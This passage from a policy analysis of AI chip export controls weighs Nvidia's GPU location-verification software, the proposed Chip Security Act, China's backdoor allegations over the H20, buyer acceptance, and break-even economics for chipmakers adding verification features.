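The usual historical precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and only one commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. CSIS adds that European and Asian companies used privacy as a selling point for rival products. So buyers can reject an American security feature. But the Clipper chip was meant to give the government access to private conversations, and buyers could easily do without it. A location check reveals much less, and a company that wants to train large AI models has fewer substitutes.

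### China's summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, which was designed for Chinese customers. The US government had said weeks earlier that it would allow H20 sales again. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025).

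In the statement TRT World quoted, the regulator gave two reasons for its suspicion. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Neither is evidence that the H20 contained such a feature.

The same evening, an Nvidia spokesperson told a Chinese newspaper that its H20 chips had no backdoors and gave nobody "any means for remote access or control", according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Geopolitechs also explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty.

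Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) connects the reply to the summons. Reber wrote that kill switches and backdoors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. He did not object to optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's location finder.

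Reber's argument is persuasive against secret access and remote shutdown, but it has little bearing on a location check that the buyer knows about. The argument also depends on the user's consent. Nvidia's November 2026 requirement for neoclouds outside the United States is harder to reconcile with that principle, because those customers can no longer simply decline the software.

The dispute partly supports the industry's warnings, because a mere proposal in Congress helped a foreign regulator justify its suspicions. But it also suggests that leaving the feature out doesn't protect a chipmaker, since the regulator accused Nvidia even though the company had announced no location check for the H20. A chipmaker might find it easier to defend a published design that outsiders could inspect than to defend a denial.

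### What each design reveals

A location check only requires a chip to reply to a message, not to carry out a command that disables it. Nvidia told Wccftech that its chips have no feature that would let the company or anyone else disable them remotely.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act also try to distinguish location verification from backdoors, kill switches and spyware, though they overstate what the bill does. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" all three. The clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring them. A nervous buyer could reasonably point out that the US government might later require them under another law.

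The designs also differ in how much they reveal:

| Design | What it reveals | Who receives it | How often | Can it stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping with a signed reply | The chip's identity and its maximum distance from each landmark | Whoever runs the landmarks | Not yet set by any rule | No |
| Fleet Intelligence, connected | Power, temperature, workload levels, memory, network use, errors, software integrity and approximate location | Nvidia and the customer | Almost continuously, with integrity checks daily or on request | No |
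| Fleet Intelligence, offline | Readings from the machine | The customer, in local files | As the customer chooses | No |
| On-site audit | Serial numbers and whatever the auditor sees | The auditor, and probably the US government | Periodically, perhaps once a year | No |
| Workload verification | What kind of computation the chip is running | Undecided | Undecided | Not by itself |
| Geofencing | Whether the chip is in an approved area | Whoever controls the system | At each check | Yes |

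Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia far more information than a location check needs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server readings as well as message delays. This data doesn't reveal a customer's files or AI models, but it does show how busy the customer's chips are. Some neoclouds may not want Nvidia to know that, because Nvidia runs its own cloud service with hundreds of thousands of chips. They may also worry that the US government could order Nvidia, as an American company, to hand over the records.

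The offline mode, which Nvidia includes in the software's published code, avoids these problems by keeping the readings on the customer's machines. But it can't time messages to an outside server, so it can't prove where a chip is.

A simple ping reveals much less. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) describes a design in which "trusted entities" run the servers that ping the chips from friendly countries, and learn little beyond which chip replied and how quickly. GeoComply, which sells location checks, doesn't name those entities. A Malaysian buyer might accept a server run by a neutral auditor more readily than one run by Nvidia or the US government.

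Workload verification would probably worry buyers most, because it checks what they do with their chips. Before the House committee's vote, Flynn objected that the bill raised the possibility of requiring it. By August 2025, House drafters had dropped it from the study list but had not ruled it out. An explicit ban on it might reassure buyers more than another promise about kill switches.

### The case that buyers would accept

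Location checks could give foreign buyers access to chips that Washington would otherwise block, so a buyer who refuses a chip with a check may not be able to get the same chip without one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues for the Chip Security Act on this basis, saying that confidence about where chips end up would let the United States spread its AI technology much more widely.

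Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology, including GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, made a similar argument in a letter to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026. OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) recorded their support the same day. The companies predicted more sales, faster approvals, larger deals and access to more markets, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, which summarises an NBC News report.

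These firms would sell the technology that the bill would encourage exporters to buy. GeoComply says its software is on more than 200 million devices, and in February 2026 it predicted that location verification would be the main method used under the act. The signatories' argument may be right, but they would profit from a verification mandate even if chip exports did not rise, so their letter is weak evidence that exports would rise.

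The argument was also weaker in June than it is now. Supporters gave Malaysia and Indonesia as examples of places where verification would make sales safer, but most buyers there didn't need a licence until November, so in June they had no approvals that verification could speed up.

For those buyers, a faster licence could be worth a lot. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud has ordered 4,000 H100s and expects to rent them out for $2 an hour each. A month's delay would cost it:

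4,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 ≈ $5.8 million

If location checks saved that month, the neocloud would refuse them only if it had a very strong objection. But BIS has not said that they would save any time, so the buyer would give up some privacy for no certain benefit.

Some buyers might want the feature for their own reasons, such as finding stolen equipment or reassuring a lender. Flynn accepts that companies have "valid commercial reasons" to pursue location verification, but he objects to the government requiring it.

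### What buyers have done so far

Southeast Asia offers the most direct evidence. By 6 November 2026, cloud companies there had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia was therefore tightening its terms in the region before the remote-access rule took effect and before Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds elsewhere. No company there has publicly refused, but a month is too short to show much, and a company that bought through a reseller might not need partner status.

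Rudometkin, the Illinois server seller who is willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence, complained to Martin about the licensing process, not the software. He said the new rules delay honest customers who have already passed background checks and risk "vilifying an entire region". We would expect this complaint if buyers minded delay more than location checks, but he is only one person, and he is a seller rather than a buyer.

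The Gulf companies G42 and Humain accepted American security and reporting terms to get Blackwell chips, so even wealthy, state-linked buyers with other potential suppliers will tolerate some oversight. But because the terms are not public, the deals don't show how Gulf buyers view location checks.

The evidence from Europe comes from other products. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of concerns about American control through its software. But cost and a wish for strategic independence also influenced them, and a fighter jet, unlike a chip, depends on its supplier for decades. European governments clearly worry about relying on American technology, but it is unknown whether a location check would change how many AI chips European companies buy.

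Beijing has limited imports of H200s, leaving a stockpile waiting in Hong Kong. It can't have been objecting to location checks, because the published H200 licence terms don't require them. According to Crawford, Beijing doesn't want to build its AI industry around American hardware. The limits also leave more of the market to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

Chinese companies seem to want the chips more than their government does. Crawford cites reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and House committee records showing that Commerce cleared sales of 879,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers in the six months to May 2026. Fear of backdoors may still be one of Beijing's reasons for limiting imports. The import figures can't show how much that fear matters, because a government that only wanted to help its own chipmakers would have set much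 the same limits.

### How scarcity and the alternatives affect the choice

Nvidia can currently demand a lot from its customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that neoclouds must tell Nvidia their customers' names and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre runs late. Many neoclouds would probably rather reveal which country their chips are in than who their customers are.

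Demand still exceeds supply, so Nvidia could lose some buyers without losing any sales. Suppose it can make 1 million chips in a year when customers want 1.3 million. Customers wanting 300,000 of those chips (23 per cent) could leave without reducing Nvidia's sales. If supply caught up with demand, losing those customers would reduce its sales by 300,000 chips. Buyers' acceptance of location checks during a shortage is therefore weak evidence that they would accept them afterwards.

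The quality of rival chips matters just as much. Flynn himself describes the American products as the higher-performance choice. If a Chinese chip did 60 per cent as much work as Nvidia's, a buyer would need about 67 per cent more of them, plus the space and power to run them. The buyer might also have to rewrite software designed for Nvidia's chips. This would be very expensive for a company training the largest models, but a ministry running a modest chatbot might not mind. Such a ministry is also the kind of buyer most likely to care about foreign oversight.

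Buyers' alternatives depend partly on whether a chipmaker or the law imposes the check. A neocloud that dislikes Nvidia's requirement could try to buy from AMD, which has announced nothing similar. The Chip Security Act would apply to both companies, so switching between them would not help. CSIS expects that chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit from distrust of American chips. But the act might still cover some of their chips, because US export law also applies to many chips made abroad with American technology.

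A buyer could also rent computing power from an American cloud company instead of owning chips. The chipmaker would still make a sale, but to the American cloud company. The local neocloud would lose the business, and a government worried about American control would have gained nothing.

### What data would isolate the effect

None of the evidence so far isolates the effect of verification on sales. In Malaysia, Nvidia's software requirement and the new licence requirement arrived in the same month, so a fall in orders there could be due to either.

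Japan and Norway are a better test because neoclouds there must use Fleet Intelligence but are not covered by the new five-country licence requirement. If the neoclouds' orders fell after 30 November relative to those of Japanese and Norwegian companies buying chips for their own use, the software would be a likely cause. The comparison should exclude neoclouds with many Chinese customers, because the remote-access rule could still affect them.

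The comparison should use orders, cancellations and lost bids rather than shipments, because during a shortage another customer will take any chip that a buyer refuses. Nvidia has these records but hasn't published them. Its sales staff could also ask departing customers why they left, although smugglers would be unlikely to give the real reason.

Some of any fall in foreign orders could come from smugglers rather than honest buyers. If 5 per cent of foreign sales went to front companies and a location check drove all of them away, foreign orders would fall by 5 per cent even if every honest buyer accepted the check. The chipmaker would lose revenue, but from sales that BIS wants to stop.

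Measuring the gains would require data from BIS, which could publish approval rates and waiting times for similar buyers in the same country, with and without location checks. Buyers who volunteer for checks may already be more trustworthy, so a fairer test would offer faster review to a randomly chosen group of applicants if they adopt the checks. The share that accepted would also show how many buyers prefer a quicker licence to keeping their chips' location private.

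## Do licence conditions repay a chipmaker's engineering costs?

Location software could repay its cost if it raised Nvidia's chance of export approval by a fraction of a percentage point. Tamper-evident hardware is much harder to justify, because it costs more, takes longer to design and brings no extra benefit if the rules accept a cheaper method. Both conclusions depend on assumptions, since neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes how much of its revenue comes from sales that need a licence, and BIS has not said how much a verification feature would improve an application's chance of approval.

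### The break-even test

A feature pays for itself if it brings in more profit each year than it costs:

Net annual gain = (R × m × Δp) + T − E − C − L

- R is a year's revenue from sales that need a licence.
- m is the profit margin on those sales. Gross margin is the best public figure, because research and overheads barely change when a company sells one more chip.
- Δp is the rise in the probability of approval that the feature brings. If BIS would approve 80 per cent of the sales without it and 85 per cent with it, Δp is 0.05.
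- T is the value of getting approved sales sooner.
- E is the engineering cost, spread over the years in which the feature is useful.
- C is the yearly cost of running it.
- L is the profit lost from buyers who leave because of it.

The test overstates the gain when chips are scarce. If BIS refuses a sale to a Malaysian neocloud and Nvidia sells the same chips to a company in Texas, an approval would have gained Nvidia almost nothing. Nvidia (2026) reported "certain supply constraints" in its filing for the quarter to 26 July. The calculations below therefore have two versions, one assuming that every extra approval adds a sale and one assuming that only one in five does.

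### How much revenue needs a licence

Nvidia missed the deadline for its October-quarter filing after finding weaknesses in its financial controls, as Dina reports in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026). The latest breakdown by country therefore covers the July quarter:

| Headquarters of Nvidia's direct customer | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $60.1 billion | 62% |
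| Taiwan | $27.0 billion | 28% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $7.9 billion | 8% |
| Elsewhere | $1.3 billion | 1% |

These figures don't show where the chips end up. When a Malaysian neocloud buys servers, Nvidia counts the revenue as Taiwanese if the seller is a Taiwanese manufacturer and as American if it is Super Micro. The share of revenue from chips that need a licence could therefore be well above or below the 38 per cent that comes from customers based outside the United States.

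The Chinese figure is also a poor guide. Nvidia says its licensed H200 shipments made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue that quarter, or under $0.9 billion. It can still sell China uncontrolled products, such as gaming and workstation chips. Washington began granting H200 licences in February 2026, but Beijing restricted the purchases and Nvidia has shipped only a fraction of what the licences allow. Nvidia assumes no Chinese sales of data-centre computing products in its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A better chance of American approval is worth very little to Nvidia in China while Beijing is stopping the sales.

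The H200 licences also show that a seemingly modest condition can be expensive. The chips must be inspected in the United States, so they incur a 25 per cent import tariff, which Nvidia says it has been unable to pass on to customers. If customs valued an H200 at $25,000, the tariff would be $6,250. By comparison, location software that cost $10 million a year and covered 500,000 chips would cost $20 per chip.

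Outside China, most of the revenue that needs a licence probably comes from neoclouds, governments and ordinary companies. In the October quarter, Nvidia earned $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers, the giant cloud companies, and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Most hyperscale customers are American, so the new requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries does not apply to them. But the second group also includes American neoclouds, and Japanese companies that need no licence.

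The calculations here assume that 5 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from sales that need a licence. That is about $21.5 billion a year, or roughly a ninth of sales to the second group. For comparison, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in total.

AMD has much less at stake. Its data-centre revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 64 per cent of its total, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). That figure includes sales of EPYC server processors, which are not AI chips.

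### Filling in the numbers

Nvidia's margin below comes from Nvidia's October-quarter results, and AMD's from 财经网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of its results.

| Input | Nvidia | AMD | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue, latest quarter × 4 | $430 billion | $34 billion | Company results |
| Part of it from AI chips and systems | All | Half | Assumption |
| Share that needs a licence | 5% | 5% | Assumption |
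| Revenue that needs a licence (R) | $21.5 billion | $850 million | Calculated |
| Gross margin (m) | 75% | 56% | Company results |
| Profit at stake (R × m) | $16.1 billion | $480 million | Calculated |
| Location software, per year | $10 million | $10 million | Assumption, from published estimates |
| Designing tamper-evident hardware | $300 million over three years | $300 million over three years | Assumption |
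| Extra parts and lost speed | 1% of the chips' price | 1% of the chips' price | Assumption |

The software cost is $7.5 million for landmark servers, $2 million to run the service and $1 million over two years for firmware. The hardware costs are guesses, because no published estimate exists. A $300 million design project would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's annual spending on research and development.

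Leaving out faster approval and lost buyers for the moment, the rise in approval probability that Nvidia's software needs is:

$10 million ÷ $16.1 billion ≈ 0.06 per cent

The same calculation gives the other results:

| Rise in approval probability needed to break even | Location software | Tamper-evident hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, every extra approval adds a sale | 0.06 points | 2 points |
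| Nvidia, one in five adds a sale | 0.3 points | 10 points |
| AMD, every extra approval adds a sale | 2 points | 23 points |
| AMD, one in five adds a sale | 10 points | Impossible |

Even if the software cost ten times what Nvidia expects, the company would need a rise of only 0.6 points. AMD has to recover the same fixed cost from about a thirtieth of the profit. It could reduce this problem by sharing landmark servers with Nvidia, since the same server could time replies from both companies' chips.

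Lost buyers matter more to a chipmaker than engineering costs. If the software raised the approval rate for a group of customers by one percentage point but drove away 1 per cent of them, the gain and loss would roughly cancel out. For Nvidia, each would be worth about $160 million a year, or 16 times the cost of the software. Nvidia also requires neoclouds to use its software in countries such as Norway and Japan, where most sales need no licence. On those sales, the requirement can drive buyers away but cannot increase approvals.

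### A gate that accepts audits

Under a gate, a chipmaker that doesn't comply can't export covered chips at all. If we also assume that a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from chips delivered abroad, the gate puts about $81 billion of gross profit a year at risk.

If BIS accepts audits, as the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would allow, audits protect the profit from licensed exports just as well as a chip feature does. The feature would then not raise the chance of approval, and its only direct benefit would be saving the cost of the audits it replaces.

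At an assumed $50,000 per audit, location software costing $10 million a year saves money once it replaces more than 200 audits a year. Nvidia could plausibly replace that many. AMD, with fewer customers, might find it cheaper to send auditors. Tamper-evident hardware on all of Nvidia's exported chips would cost about $1.2 billion a year, so it would have to replace more than 20,000 audits a year to save money.

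Whether avoiding audits repays the chipmaker's engineering costs depends on how many audits the software replaces, what they cost and who pays for them. If data centres pay, the chipmaker saves nothing directly. It benefits only if customers buy more chips, or pay more for them, because the software spares them an audit.

### A gate that demands a chip feature

If the rule required the specific feature and allowed no substitute, the whole $81 billion in profit would depend on having it. Tamper-evident hardware, at $1.2 billion a year, would then cost about 1.5 per cent of the profit it protected. On the same assumptions, AMD would spend about $140 million to protect $2.4 billion, or 6 per cent, so both companies would build the feature.

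This assumes that the government would stop the exports. Nvidia would be risking about $108 billion of revenue a year, and Commerce seems very unlikely to block that much American trade because a sensor was late. It seems more likely to grant an extension, especially if AMD were late too. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act includes a waiver. A chipmaker that expects an extension has a reason to wait, and the more chipmakers wait, the harder it becomes for Commerce to refuse an extension.

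Still, the threat doesn't need to be very credible to persuade Nvidia. By these figures, the hardware is worth building if Nvidia sees more than about a 1.5 per cent chance that BIS would enforce the gate, or about 7 per cent if it could resell most of the blocked chips in the US. That assumes BIS would accept the hardware once built. If Nvidia is unsure what would pass, it might sensibly wait for the technical standard before spending $300 million.

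### A reward of faster approval

Suppose BIS leaves exports without the feature legal but decides a month sooner on chips that have it. If a year's delay reduces the value of a dollar of profit by 10 per cent, the month is worth this much to Nvidia:

T = $16.1 billion × 10% ÷ 12 ≈ $134 million a year

Nvidia's gain would cover the cost of the location software 13 times over, but less than half the cost of tamper-evident hardware. That hardware would cost about $315 million a year if Nvidia fitted it only to chips that need a licence. AMD would gain about $4 million, which is less than the software costs. To break even on the software, Nvidia would need to save about two days per sale and AMD about two and a half months.

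A long wait can also end a sale. Nvidia warns investors that business opportunities may "evaporate" before a licensing decision. If one sale in 50 fell through during the extra month, Nvidia would lose about $320 million a year, more than twice the cost of the delay. A reward that prevented those losses could just about pay for the hardware.

The outcome therefore depends mostly on how much time BIS really saves. It also depends on whether the chips sit unsold during the wait, because a chipmaker with other customers waiting can ship to them instead.

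### Whether a gate produces more than the minimum

Economists would expect a licence condition that acts as a gate to make the cheapest accepted method worth buying but give chipmakers no reason to build anything stronger. This is only a limited problem for location software, which may itself be the cheapest method for a company with hundreds of customers. Adding a landmark server to improve its precision costs only a few thousand dollars a year by the lower published estimates, so a chipmaker might add some just to reduce false alarms.

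Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software doesn't yet support attestation on Hopper chips, which feature in many of the known smuggling cases. If a licence condition accepted audits of those chips instead, Nvidia would have little reason to add that support. Its incentive is weaker still because the condition might not apply to Hopper chips already abroad, and because Nvidia now earns most of its revenue from Blackwell.

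The argument is much stronger for tamper-evident hardware. If a licence condition accepts audits or pings, the hardware costs a chipmaker hundreds of millions of dollars and wins no extra approvals. Even if the condition specifically required tamper evidence, chipmakers would tend to build the weakest sensor that passed, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the old performance limits.

A chipmaker may have reasons outside the formula to exceed the minimum. Nvidia clearly does, since it imposed its software requirement on foreign neoclouds with no gate in force. Its board is investigating whether the company breached export controls, according to Dina, and Nvidia told investors that it must rely on its partners' compliance programmes because it doesn't control its products after sale. Proof of where its chips are could help it in the next inquiry, but that is a reason to prefer software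 that it can deploy in months over a sensor that might arrive in 2029.

### What reduces the gain in practice

The exclusion for American buyers removes many of the sales on which a feature could earn the chipmaker a reward. If American companies bought four of every five chips shipped to Malaysia, only one in five would need a licence. Refusing a licence would also hurt the chipmaker less, because the refused neocloud's customers could rent from an American cloud company in the same city, which would then need more chips.

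BIS also reduces the incentive to build the feature whenever it approves a sale without it. If BIS already approves 95 per cent of such sales, even a feature that guaranteed approval would raise the chance by only five percentage points. Commerce reportedly cleared 879,000 American AI chips for Chinese buyers in six months under published terms that required no location check. Nvidia says its H200 licences covered "small amounts", so other products may account for much of that total.

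The same filing gives some evidence of the terms of unpublished licences. Nvidia says the government has already imposed conditions that limit foreign companies' ability to build large clusters of chips and rent them out, but mentions chip tracking only as a condition the government "may" add. This suggests that none of Nvidia's licences, including those for the Gulf, required tracking by August 2026, although companies tend to word such warnings loosely.

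Staff shortages at BIS make faster approval more valuable but harder to deliver. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises an April Bloomberg report that staffing shortages, licensing bottlenecks and shifting policy at the bureau could slow American chip exports. BIS has since added a licence requirement for five more countries. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS also struggles with verification because of its small budget and outdated technology.

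Suppose BIS receives and decides 100 applications a month and has a backlog of 300, so each applicant waits three months. If 20 of each month's applications involve verified chips and go to the front of the queue, they get decisions almost at once, while the other 80 wait nearly four months. That gives the first companies a strong incentive to adopt the feature. But if all 100 applications involve verified chips, everyone waits three months again. The reward lasts only if verification also makes each application quicker to review, or if BIS hires more people.

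Some licences have come quickly. The government said in July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again, and the first licences followed in August. It changed its H200 policy in January 2026 and granted licences from February. Both decisions had support from the top of the administration, so they are weak evidence of how long a Malaysian neocloud will wait.

### Rules that change before a chip is ready

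Several recent rules lasted less time than it takes to design a new chip:

| Rule or restriction | Start | What ended or changed it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limits on computing power and link speed | October 2022 | BIS replaced the limits in October 2023 | 12 months |
| Limits that let Nvidia sell the H20 without a licence | October 2023 | The government required a licence in April 2025 | 18 months |
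| Halt to H20 sales | April 2025 | The government granted licences from August 2025 | 4 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it | 4 months |

The list includes only rules that changed. The basic licence requirement for selling an H100 to China has lasted more than four years. But a reward for verification would probably depend on a rule's detailed terms, which change more often than its main prohibition.

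Nvidia produced the A800 within about a month of the first limits and the H20 within a few months of the second, because it was altering existing designs. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location software could be ready in about a year. A new package with a tamper sensor would take longer, and the calculation below assumes three years.

Nvidia also commits far in advance to buying parts and factory capacity. Those commitments rose to $390 billion in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer. They would cover more than three years of production at that quarter's costs of about $29 billion, but less time if sales keep growing. A change to the package could therefore affect orders Nvidia has already placed.

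The risk of reversal acts as a discount on the investment. If a rule has probability s of surviving each year and the feature takes n years to build, the expected number of years in which the feature earns a reward is:

Expected years of reward = sⁿ ÷ (1 − s)

If the rule has an even chance of surviving each year, a chipmaker can expect one year of reward from software that takes one year to build, but only three months from hardware that takes three years. The chipmaker can also stop paying for the software's servers if the rule disappears.

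A small reward that lasts can be worth more to a chipmaker than a large one that might be withdrawn. If the hardware raised Nvidia's approval rate by five points, it would earn Nvidia about $590 million a year after deducting the cost of extra parts and lost speed. Three months of that would be about $150 million, half the design cost. If the rule had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, the expected reward would equal about seven years of those earnings, or $4.3 billion.

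Nvidia has experienced this risk directly. After the new licence requirement arrived, it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the last 18 days of one quarter (Nvidia, 2025), in addition to taking the $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplies. In its 2026 filing, the company warned that a new product may face new export controls by the time it is ready for market. The warning is about whole chips, but it applies equally to a feature whose value depends on one rule.

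Policy can also shift in favour of verification. Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would give an advantage to a company that had started early. But the company could get most of that advantage from location software for $10 million a year, so the possibility of a new law is a weak reason to spend $300 million on hardware as well.

### Terms that would make the features pay

Congress or BIS could publish a standard that becomes stricter on fixed dates. For example, it could require chips to prove which country they are in by 2028, to prove their location within 100 km by 2030, and to erase their keys when someone opens them by 2032. A chipmaker could then plan a sensor for a particular generation of chips, knowing that rivals would have to do the same.

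Senator Cotton and Representative Huizenga came closest to this in the original Chip Security Act, where they planned a second set of requirements. But neither of their bills specified what that set would contain, and later versions made it optional, which removed most of its value to a company deciding whether to start designing.

The main objection is that officials can't know today what will be feasible in 2032. The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet asked for a review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. Nvidia also argues that government mandates in chip design could introduce vulnerabilities and expose it to liability. A standard that specified results and left the design to companies would partly address these concerns, but someone would still have to test whether a sensor resisted a skilled attacker. Congress could also change the dates, so the schedule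 would be reliable only if lawmakers kept to it.

A licence exception for verified chips would be a much larger reward, because it would remove both the risk of refusal and the wait. If BIS currently approved 80 per cent of Nvidia's applications after three months, the exception would be worth up to:

($16.1 billion × 0.2) + (3 × $134 million) ≈ $3.6 billion a year

Even if the exception had only a 50% chance of surviving each year, the extra approvals would repay the cost of designing tamper-evident hardware provided each one added a sale, but not if only one in five did.

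Supporters of the Chip Security Act have argued for the general idea of a licence exception for verified chips, for example in the Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, but have not drafted one. BIS has already made a similar trade for American buyers, whose suppliers file reports instead of applying for licences. The exception would extend that treatment to foreign buyers who could pass a technical test.

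The objection to a licence exception is that BIS could no longer examine the buyer before the sale. A Chinese company can still remotely use a chip verified to be in Malaysia, and a front company could install its chips, pass the first checks and move them later. BIS could limit the exception to buyers it had already vetted, which would make it resemble validated end user status, or cap the number of chips each buyer could receive. Either limit would make the exception safer but less valuable to the chipmaker.

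A smaller change would be to set shorter review deadlines for chips with stronger features. BIS could promise a decision in 30 days for chips with signed location checks and in ten days for chips that also had tamper evidence. House drafters proposed faster licensing for improved mechanisms in 2025, without specifying a number of days, but Huizenga's June 2026 amendment dropped the idea. By the earlier calculation, getting a decision 20 days sooner would be worth about $90 million a year to Nvidia, far less than the hardware would cost. Shorter deadlines could therefore encourage chipmakers to add location software, but probably not to develop a tamper sensor.

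A deadline is also hard to meet without enough staff. If applications were approved automatically when BIS missed the deadline, BIS might let through sales that it should have stopped. If they were denied automatically, the deadline would be worthless to the exporter. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accrediting private auditors to do some of the verification, which could free officials to review licences. But cheaper audits would make a chip feature less attractive wherever BIS accepted either. If an audit cost $10,000 instead of $50,000, Nvidia's location software would have to replace 1,000 audits a year, rather than 200, to pay for itself.
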